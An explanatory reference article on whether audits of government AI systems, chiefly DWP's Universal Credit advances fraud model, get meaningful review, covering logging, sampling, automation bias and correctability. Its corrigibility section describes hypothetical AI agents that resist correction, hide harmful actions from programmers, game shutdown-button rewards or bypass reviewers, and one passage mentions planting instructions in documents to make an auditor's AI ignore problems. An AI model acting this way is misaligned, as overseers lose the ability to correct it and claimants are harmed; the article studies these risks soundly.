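# Whether audits of government AI systems receive meaningful review

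## What is an audit of a government AI system, and when is its review meaningful?

Governments use AI systems to score benefit claims, match faces, choose cases for inspection and advise officials. An audit of such a system is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it, and it ends in written findings. A finding is the auditor's statement of whether the system, or the agency using it, meets a criterion, with the evidence. A recommendation is what the auditor asks a named body to do about a finding. An audit changes a system only if someone with the power to change it reads the findings, decides what to do and does it. The public can rely on the result only if someone else then checks it.

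### One finding, from record to result

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Since May 2022, a machine-learning model trained on past claims has scored these requests for the risk of fraud. If a request scores above a certain level, DWP pauses payment, a caseworker reviews the request, and the claimant has to find and send more evidence. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the safeguards: the caseworker makes the decision, sees no score, and does not know whether the model sent the case.

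The first step is to keep a record. DWP holds the model's prediction and the caseworker's decision for each request, so an analyst can compare how often the model flags a group with how often those flags prove right. A full audit trail needs much more, because it must let an outsider reconstruct what the system did and what people did with the result. Even DWP's simpler record was missing a lot of data. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions, so DWP could analyse only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, which was age. It also analysed a few other characteristics for which it had data, including whether the claimant was a UK national.

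From the record comes the finding. DWP's statisticians computed, for each group,

$$\text{relative likelihood} = \frac{\text{share of the group's requests that the model flagged}}{\text{share of the comparison group's requests that it flagged}}$$

and then the same ratio for the share of flagged requests that caseworkers refused. DWP's criterion is that the two ratios should agree: if the model flags a group more often, more of those flags should turn out to be right. Claimants under 35 met it. For claimants aged 45 and over, the model raised more flags and fewer of them were right. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, with no higher rate of refusals to justify it. In October 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that the model was over-referring both groups. It relied on DWP's figures for this and did not measure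 the model itself.

UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an earlier National Audit Office report that had already recorded weekly fairness checks, prompted by some evidence of bias involving older claimants. DWP then promised to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 accounts, according to the legal charity Public Law Project in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. In those accounts, DWP stated that the results raised no "immediate concerns" but withheld the analysis, arguing that publication would weaken the model as a fraud control. Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that it showed "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

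The National Audit Office did not recommend that DWP reduce the disparities, although one would expect it to. Its six recommendations covered strategy, controls, data quality, new technology, overpayment targets and extending DWP's methods to other benefits. The Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that questions departments about the auditor's reports, had asked in January 2025 only to see the results of the 2024 analysis, "in confidence if necessary". HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* record that the government agreed, and DWP briefed the members privately that June.

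The fourth step is a reader with authority. The committee can summon DWP's most senior official and publish his answers, but it cannot retrain the model or switch it off. Only DWP, which runs the system, can do that, so the fifth step, the decision, fell to DWP. In July 2025, three months before the auditor reported, DWP decided to keep the model running, retrain it, and measure again. It set no date for the retraining, which it described as part of normal maintenance. Its reasons for keeping the model were that a human decides every flagged case, legitimate claimants wait a median of one extra day, and the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection does. It also cited savings but gave no figure. The savings are small, at less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 refused requests, according to a letter from the department's head quoted in Civil Service World's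 *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

The remaining question is whether anyone verified a change. DWP wrote to the committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), but that is the agency's own account. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), an outside body that oversees the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry in August 2026 with no further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the IMA information, some of it classified, indicating that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't resolve the finding, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners too often if it uses something correlated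 with being foreign. The IMA's summary doesn't mention a retrained model or a second measurement.

### What is and is not an audit

DWP's fairness assessment is the most informative public document about the model, but it is not an audit, because DWP wrote it about its own system. Agencies produce several other kinds of document that people easily mistake for audits. In an impact assessment, the agency writes down whom a system might harm and how it intends to prevent that, before the system goes live. In a pre-deployment test, the agency measures the system's performance before using its outputs. DWP had four more models at that stage in late 2025. Routine monitoring takes place while the system is in use, and the people who run the system usually do it.

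Auditors often have little evidence beyond forecasts, test results and monitoring data, so it matters that these are patchy. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), in which twelve national audit offices compared their governments' readiness for AI, found that agencies did not consistently build monitoring and evaluation into their AI projects, and that what they did measure was often efficiency.

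Researchers sometimes define audits more broadly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA, counts a laboratory's own validation of the software as an audit. Under the definition above, that validation would qualify only if the people who did it were not the people who run the software. The paper also argues that an audit does not end with measuring performance, because the organisation must also answer for acting on the results. This point holds under either definition.

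### Who audits, and what they can compel

Five kinds of auditor do this work, including inspectors general and supreme audit institutions. An inspector general is an auditor and investigator who works inside a US department but is supposed to act independently of its management. A supreme audit institution is a country's independent national auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or Britain's National Audit Office. The head of the National Audit Office is an Officer of the House of Commons (National Audit Office, *Report on Accounts*, 2026).

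| Auditor | Reports to | Can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | The agency's managers or board | Whatever management allows |
| Inspector general | The head of the department, and Congress | The department's records; documents from contractors, by subpoena |
| Supreme audit institution | Usually the legislature | Government records, by law |
| Hired firm | Whoever signed the contract | What the contract grants |
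| Outside researcher | The public | Only what freedom of information law opens to anyone |

Everything in the last column concerns information. These auditors generally cannot order an agency to change a system or stop using it. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the US Department of Veterans Affairs correct its AI inventory, the published list of AI systems it says it uses. Twenty-one months later, GAO director Carol Harris told Congress in *Veterans Affairs* (2025) that the department had not done so. GAO can keep the recommendation open and keep telling Congress about it.

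An internal reviewer can have the power to act but lack independence. According to HM Treasury, DWP has promised that a team separate from the one running its models will oversee the fairness analysis and report problems to an internal governance board. That board could act the same day, but it belongs to a department that sets itself an annual target for savings from counter-fraud work (£1.7 billion in 2024–25), and the models exist to help meet that target.

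### Why it matters more in government

A person who needs Universal Credit can apply to only one agency, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's fraud filter can change banks. The agency's decision also has legal force. It determines whether the person gets the money, and someone who disagrees with it can only appeal or make a new request. US federal rules reflect these higher stakes by classifying AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

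Then there is repetition. A careless caseworker makes mistakes one at a time, while a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case it touches. The clearest example from DWP involves no AI at all. From 2015 its staff worked from incorrect guidance on averaging the fluctuating earnings of people who claim Carer's Allowance. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) Sir Peter Schofield, the department's head, estimated that this had affected about 26,000 people. DWP did not know which ones, so it expected to search up to 200,000 cases over about two years. A model applied to 1.4 million requests a year can spread an error faster than a page of guidance can. Undoing it takes correctability, the agency's practical ability to stop a system, change it and repair past decisions. (AI researchers use a similar word, corrigibility, for a system's own disposition to accept correction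 and shutdown.)

The harm in the advances case was probably modest for most people, because a refused claimant can ask again and a median delay of one day is short. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and even a day can matter to someone who has applied for an advance because they have no money.

### Five tests of meaningful review

No law or auditing standard sets out the following tests in this form. They are this reference's own yardstick. Review of a finding is meaningful when:

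1. the finding reaches someone who can change or stop the system;
2. that person can judge it;
3. that person is independent of those who built or run the system;
4. that person records a reasoned decision by a deadline;
5. someone other than the agency checks the result.

The first and third tests are hard to meet together because whoever can switch a system off usually works for the agency that switched it on. Reviewers therefore count as independent here if they are independent of the team that built or operates the system, and ideally of whoever has to meet its savings target. They can still work in government. DWP easily passes the first test, but on the third, its assessment shows only that the department judged its own model.

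The second test is harder than it looks, as DWP's result on nationality shows. When the model flagged non-UK nationals, caseworkers refused the request about as often as they did for flagged UK nationals. The model therefore meets one common definition of fairness, that flags should be equally accurate for every group, but the same numbers are a warning under DWP's own criterion. DWP also describes them in two ways, as equal refusal rates in its results and as a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals in its conclusion. A reader who misses the difference cannot weigh the finding, and HM Treasury states that the government has no set standard for fairness analysis.

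Deadlines matter because a finding can reach the right person every year and still lose its force. The National Audit Office has qualified its opinion on DWP's accounts for 38 years in a row because the level of fraud and error in benefits meant it could not confirm that the department had spent the money as Parliament intended. After the 37th time, Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that a qualification "maybe starts to lose its effect". DWP met only half of the fourth test for the advances model, because it recorded its reasons but set no date. On the fifth test, IMA was independent of DWP, but its published reasons do not address whether the disparities shrank.

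The five tests don't require the agency to agree with the auditor, so a rejected recommendation can still have been meaningfully reviewed. In 2026 the committee asked DWP to tell people who report suspected benefit fraud more about what happened next. The government refused, but gave its reasons in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*: there is generally no lawful basis for disclosing the progress or result of an investigation to a third party, and updates could prejudice the investigation.

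A department can accept a recommendation without doing what it asks. DWP agreed in 2021 to set annual targets for fraud and error, then deferred them, and in 2025 announced a "multi-year ambition" instead. When the Public Accounts Committee asked in 2026 what DWP would do about the root causes of its own payment errors, the government agreed and marked the recommendation as implemented, citing what the department already reports each year. The committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026), as summarised by the site Beyond the Vote, asked for specific actions. If a department rejects a recommendation, there is no change to verify, so the fifth test applies to its reasons. For example, a lawyer outside DWP can check whether data protection law forbids what the department says it forbids.

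## What must a system record, and who can read the record?

An auditor usually arrives months after a decision, when the official has forgotten the case and the vendor may have replaced the model. The auditor then has to rely on the log, the record of events that the system writes as it runs. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) name incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI. They write that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional because they work on several projects at once.

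### One refused advance

Suppose a woman of 52 asks DWP for a £400 advance on Universal Credit. (The case is invented, but the process follows DWP's.) The fraud model scores her request at 0.82, above a cut-off of 0.80, so DWP pauses the payment. A caseworker asks for her tenancy agreement, sees that the address on it differs from the one on file, and refuses the advance. Nine days later a colleague notices a typing error in the address on file and pays her. A full audit trail of this case would hold seven items.

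| Item | In this case | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Her details as DWP held them that morning, typing error included | Whether the fault lay in the data or in the model |
| Model and rule version | The version of the model in use, and the cut-off of 0.80 | Which other requests went through the same version |
| Output | "Pause payment" | Whether the model or something else stopped the money |
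| Confidence | 0.82 | Whether she was a borderline case |
| What the official saw | Her form and documents, but no score | Whether the score could have swayed the caseworker |
| What the official did, and why | Refused, because the addresses differed | Whether the caseworker checked anything |
| Later corrections | Refusal reversed after nine days | Whether the model's flag was right |

The last row matters most for DWP's fairness test of this model, because the test treats a refusal as a sign that the flag was right. If the correction never reaches the record, her refusal counts as a success for the model, and a retrained model may learn from it.

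A confidence score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean an 82% chance of fraud. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI assurance in public services, describes its own scores as part of the procedure for routing outputs to reviewers, not as validated confidence in the final answer. It also notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The audit trail must therefore include the requests that scored 0.79 and went through without review, so that an auditor can count missed fraud as well as false alarms.

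### What language models and agents add

DWP's model takes in a row of data and returns a number, but a language model takes in text, and any of that text can change its answer. The audit trail therefore needs to include the whole prompt, both the agency's standing instructions and the official's question. Some systems first search a library of guidance and paste what they find into the prompt. For these systems, the audit trail also needs to keep the passages as they read that day, because the agency may later correct the guidance.

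An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses other software along the way. Each use is called a tool call. If an agent handling the £400 request queries a housing database and the database times out, the agent might draft a refusal saying that it could not verify the address. The draft would read as if the address had been checked and had failed. A reviewer could tell that the check never ran only from the logged tool call and the database's response.

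A reviewer who reads only that draft comes at the end of a chain of choices already made by other people or the software, a position Santoro (2026) describes in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that the usual models of human oversight assume a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories and gives a person one output. Santoro concludes that audits come too late and that governments should build limits into a system before they use it. His main illustration, a city platform that gradually shifts investment towards prosperous neighbourhoods, is hypothetical. But even if he is right, an auditor would need a record of who set the system's objective, when, and who approved it, so his argument extends the audit trail to earlier decisions rather than replacing it.

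Agencies often rent a language model over the internet, and the vendor can change the model without changing the product's name. An agency can guard against this by pinning the version, which means requesting one fixed release and logging its identifier. *Beyond accuracy* recommends pinned versions for comparing a system's settings and for repeating an unchanged test. Pinning doesn't guarantee that an auditor can replay a decision, because vendors retire old versions and a language model can answer the same prompt differently twice. The agency therefore has to store the original answer. It should also store any explanation the model wrote, since the official may have relied on it, but the explanation is also model output and doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

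### Proving that nobody altered the log

An agency that holds its own log can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, the bars mean "joined to", and $H$ is the hash function.

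A toy function simple enough to check by hand shows how this works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 5, the scores 82, 64 and 90 produce the fingerprints 20, 10 and 63. If someone changes the first score from 82 to 72, so that the model appears never to have flagged the woman's request, the fingerprints become 10, 37 and 58, because changing an entry changes its own fingerprint and every later one.

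In practice the procedure has four steps:

1. The system writes an entry and joins it to the previous fingerprint.
2. It computes the new fingerprint and stores it beside the entry.
3. Every night, say, the agency sends the latest fingerprint to someone it does not control, such as the national auditor.
4. When the audit comes, the auditor recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the fingerprints received at the time.

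The third step carries most of the weight. Whoever holds the log can rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it in seconds, and the new chain will be perfectly consistent. It just won't match the copy outside. (The toy function is useless for this purpose, since it has only 97 possible fingerprints and a forger could easily find an edit that leaves the last one unchanged. Cryptographers designed real functions such as SHA-256 to make that infeasible.)

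Even an intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the outsider received the fingerprint. If the caseworker logs "documents checked" without opening the documents, the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. If staff handle a decision by email, outside the system, the log has no entry for it and the chain shows no gap. An auditor can partly test whether the log is complete by comparing it with a record that someone else keeps, such as by matching paused requests against the payments ledger. To check whether the entries are true, the auditor has to go back to the claimant's documents.

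### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, will make logging compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to Verma and colleagues, these include systems for social welfare and law enforcement. (The Act does not bind DWP, since Britain has left the EU.)

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the user of the system, in this case the agency. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty to keep the logs, and the European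 Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

The Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, where the log must at least show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 sets no such minimum for a benefits system, so a log that omits the caseworker's reasons might well comply.

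The retention duties also cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor hosts the system, the agency may hold no logs, and its auditor's access to them depends on the contract. An agency that kept logs for only the minimum six months could not have traced an error as old as DWP's faulty guidance on Carer's Allowance, which dated from 2015.

None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems would have come under them in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them for reasons that include the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory structures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered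 by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency could therefore start using a benefits model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and have no logging duty under the Act for almost three years.

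Further delay would need another amendment, but preparations remain limited. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### How many files an auditor has to read

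A complete log of a million decisions is too long for anyone to read, so auditors draw a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 300 files at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of drawing 300 clean files is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that the auditor cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

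If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%, or 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. With no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean files. A single error among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The sample gives much less certainty about small groups. If only 15 of the 300 files concern foreign nationals, and all 15 have no errors, the error rate for foreign nationals could still be as high as 18%. To estimate a group's error rate more precisely, an auditor has to sample that group deliberately.

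The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only half of them, the 300 apparently clean files are compatible with twice the error rate, about 20,000 wrong decisions in a million.

### Whether people catch a machine's errors

Most research on how many errors human readers catch concerns judges, caseworkers and police officers who check an output as it arrives, not auditors who review it later. But both groups have to recognise when a plausible result is wrong.

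The best-known critique is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and compared what they require with evidence of what people can do. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Green objects that adding a token human is enough to avoid such a rule, and that a human already decides in most high-stakes uses. Other policies rely on officials' discretion to override the algorithm, but the studies he reviews find that people tend to override it in the wrong cases. In several US jurisdictions, judges often rejected a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A third group of policies requires "meaningful" oversight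 without defining it.

Officials also defer too readily to automated systems. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Green cites findings that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. He concludes that oversight rules can do harm because they make a flawed system look safe and shift blame from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it.

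The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. So the laboratory results probably overstate how badly a motivated caseworker would do.

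Even if they overstate the problem, human checking is still not safe. The European Commission (2025) ran an experiment in which HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow the AI when it was not programmed for fairness as when it was. Because the participants worked in the relevant professions, the result is hard to attribute to bored online workers. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), also warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

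Working conditions also affect how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing AI-suggested labels corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. If an agency's software lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written reason to disagree, they will probably agree more often. To balance the effort, the agency would have to require reasons for agreement too, or at least for a sample of agreements.

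Whether explanations help may depend on what is measured. Green cites studies in which an explanation made people trust a wrong recommendation more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer, but that is a different outcome from helping people catch wrong advice. The experiment also measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is a rough measure because agreeing with correct advice is not an error.

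The difficulty of measuring automation bias has legal consequences. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), expert testimony seems for now to be the only workable way to prove that an overseer was influenced by automation bias, partly because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, avoids that problem by testing only whether a different score would have changed the decision on the same applicant. An agency could run the same test on a sample of its cases. It could also have officials record a provisional decision before they see the output, or insert cases with known errors and count how many the staff catch. DWP's arrangement, in which the caseworker never sees the score, removes one source of bias, but it also prevents the caseworker from pointing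 out that a score looks wrong.

Few published government assurances come with such figures. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public algorithm register's entry for Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. The entry stresses that the caseworker has the final say. The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because staff may trust a tool that they believe simply implements the law. A log of how often caseworkers overrode Avola, and how often they were right to, would show whether that trust is deserved. Green goes further, proposing that an agency publish evidence that its form of oversight works and be barred from using the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved the case for it.

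### What outsiders get to see

Independent auditors often cannot get the files. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) recall that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The British government dropped a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge and never released further information about it.

Perhaps more often, an agency hands over incomplete data. To find out how much such data can mislead, Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models. One predicted reoffending among about 25,800 people on parole in Georgia, and the other predicted public health insurance coverage for about 221,700 people in New York. They measured the gap between racial groups on good data, then degraded the data and measured the gap again.

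Sample size strongly affected the audits' findings. In the parole case, the model disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points. With 1,000 records, more than 10% of the simulated audits found a disadvantage for white people instead, and with 500 records about 25% did. The 300 files that suffice for a rough limit on the overall error rate are therefore far too few to compare groups, unless the disparity is very large. When the records lacked a column for one of the model's important inputs, auditors had to rerun the model without it and could underestimate a large disparity or miss it altogether.

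Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records so that an agency can share them without exposing anybody, did worst. One of the four generators that Zaccour and colleagues tried made the models look fair whatever the true disparity, and the other three understated it. An agency that offers an auditor synthetic records for honest privacy reasons may still hide disparities.

Plain tables of counts were much more reliable. A table of right and wrong predictions for each group gave accurate results even after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals, as long as the sample was large. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it investigated the tax administration's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance in 2021, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor needs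 individual records to see why a disparity arises, and Zaccour and colleagues recommend tables as a complement to that access, not a substitute.

Under the EU's amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand documentation from the national regulator, which must obtain it from the provider or the agency where necessary. But the Act also lets providers and agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, on condition that no other party gets access and that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An outside auditor who wants to repeat the test therefore needs another legal way to get the same data, which may already have been deleted.

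### Auditors who read with AI

Some auditors now use AI to help review their evidence. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from inspections of healthcare facilities. An auditor could review the log of a benefits system in the same way.

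Software can read all million files, which eliminates sampling error, but it can still misjudge some of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 of the million decisions are wrong, and that the auditor's AI catches 90% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 1% of the correct ones. It will flag 9,000 real errors and 9,900 correct decisions, so more than half of the flags a person checks will be false alarms. The other 1,000 errors will be in unflagged files, which nobody checks.

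An auditor who relies on these results is also exposed to automation bias, and no caseworker comes after the auditor to notice a mistake. If the agency and the auditor use the same underlying model, the model may miss the same mistake in the audit that it made in the decision. Someone at the audited agency or its vendor could also plant text in a document that instructs the auditor's AI to ignore a problem. The auditor should at least keep the same records it asks the agency to keep, including prompts, model version and outputs, so that a second reader can trace each finding to a source document.

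To learn how much the AI missed, the auditor still has to draw a random sample of the files it did not flag and have people read them. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, the unflagged files could still contain almost 10,000 errors, by the calculation above.

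## What makes a government AI system correctable?

After an auditor shows that a model flags too many older claimants, someone still has to stop or change the model and repair the decisions it has already affected. The obstacle can be either the software or the agency. Researchers who worry about powerful future AI have concentrated on the software, asking whether it would resist correction. For most systems that score or sort cases, the agency is the more likely obstacle.

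### Why software might resist correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says a corrigible AI system must meet at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it must repair it or at least tell them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

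A system could fail all four without any instinct for survival. Suppose an agent's only goal is to cut losses from benefit fraud. Its programmers notice that it is suspending honest people's payments, and they decide to give it a different goal. The agent ranks every option by its present goal, including letting the programmers make the change. It would cut fraud less with a new goal, so accepting the change ranks low, and hiding the suspended payments from the programmers may rank higher. This would be true even if the agent had accurate information that the programmers meant to give it the other goal all along, because it would still rank its options by the goal it has.

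Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button, because the agent would still gain by finding a way to influence its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

They then tried to solve a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Until the button is pressed, it should do its normal job.

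The second and third conditions pull against each other. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its job if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. With a reward of 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button. With a reward of 50, it gains by getting someone to press it, and alarming behaviour might be the quickest way. The natural answer is to make the two outcomes equally valuable. Under a method known as utility indifference, the agent's score is

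$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

where $U_N$ is the score for the normal job, $U_S$ is the score for shutting down, and $f(a_1)$ is compensation, which depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The agent now expects the same score whether or not its shutdown button is pressed, and it will shut down on command. But Soares and colleagues show that it won't spend even a little effort making the systems it builds obey the button, because the compensation makes up for whatever it loses by neglecting them. It can also exploit the compensation. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it does nothing. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands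 tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The formula then calculates the compensation from heads alone, and the expected score rises to 10.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution, and researchers are still working on the problem. Nayebi (2026) defines corrigibility by the same five conditions. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead proposes AI whose goal is to shut down, so that a system that learned how to escape control would switch itself off rather than do harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this less serious than they did.

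All of this concerns agents that pursue a fixed score and are capable enough to see their programmers as an obstacle. DWP's fraud model isn't such an agent. Soares and colleagues pointed out that people could simply stop and modify the AI systems of 2015.

### When deferring to a reviewer pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a system that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit her. The system can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the system off. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, since she allows the action exactly when it helps her. The system then has no reason to disable the switch, because her use of it is evidence about what would benefit her.

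Suppose an AI agent at a benefits agency is deciding whether to suspend a payment that looks fraudulent. Using invented points, suspending it is worth +10 if the claim is fraudulent and −20 if the claimant is honest and loses her rent money. The agent estimates the probability of fraud at 0.6.

- Acting unchecked is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$.
- Switching off, which leaves the payment alone, is worth 0.
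- Deferring to a perfect reviewer is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

Now let the reviewer judge either kind of case correctly with probability $q$. She approves a justified suspension with probability $q$ and wrongly approves an unjustified one with probability $1-q$, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10q + 0.4 \times (-20)(1-q) = 14q - 8$$

Deferring to the reviewer beats switching the system off only when $q$, the probability that the reviewer is right, exceeds 8/14, or about 0.57. Deferring is worth 4.6 if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, but −1 if the reviewer guesses at random, in which case the agency would do better to leave suspicious payments alone.

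A single $q$ can't show that automation bias produces errors mostly in one direction. A reviewer who approves everything gets all the justified suspensions right and all the unjustified ones wrong, so deferring to her is worth −2, the same as having no reviewer. But if she still approved every justified suspension and stopped just over a quarter of the unjustified ones, deferring would be better than switching off.

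The system's confidence matters as well. If the agent puts the chance of fraud at 0.9, acting unchecked is worth 7 and deferring is worth $11q - 2$, so the reviewer has to be right more than 82% of the time before the agent gains by waiting for her. If the 0.9 is itself a mistake, the agent bypasses a reviewer whom it should have consulted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a system whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

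$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much the system gains by waiting for review instead of taking its best option without review, $\pi'$ measures how steeply the reviewer's chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the system's best guess. The first term is large when the system is unsure and the reviewer can tell good actions from bad. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they came at random. *The Off-Switch Game* gives an example where the second term is larger, in which a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

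Systems built to be always very unsure would be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions they have to choose between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not assume a bell curve and allows any pattern of belief and human error, but the system's choice still depends on only a few statistics about those beliefs and errors.

The model is much simplified. It covers one decision and one reviewer, who knows what the system plans to do. Reviewing carries no penalty. If each review in the example subtracted one point, the reviewer would have to be right 64% of the time instead of 57%. She is also the system's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a system with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

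Soares and colleagues' deeper objection to relying on uncertainty is that a system can be unsure what people want and still have a fixed, faulty method of finding out. In their example, a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

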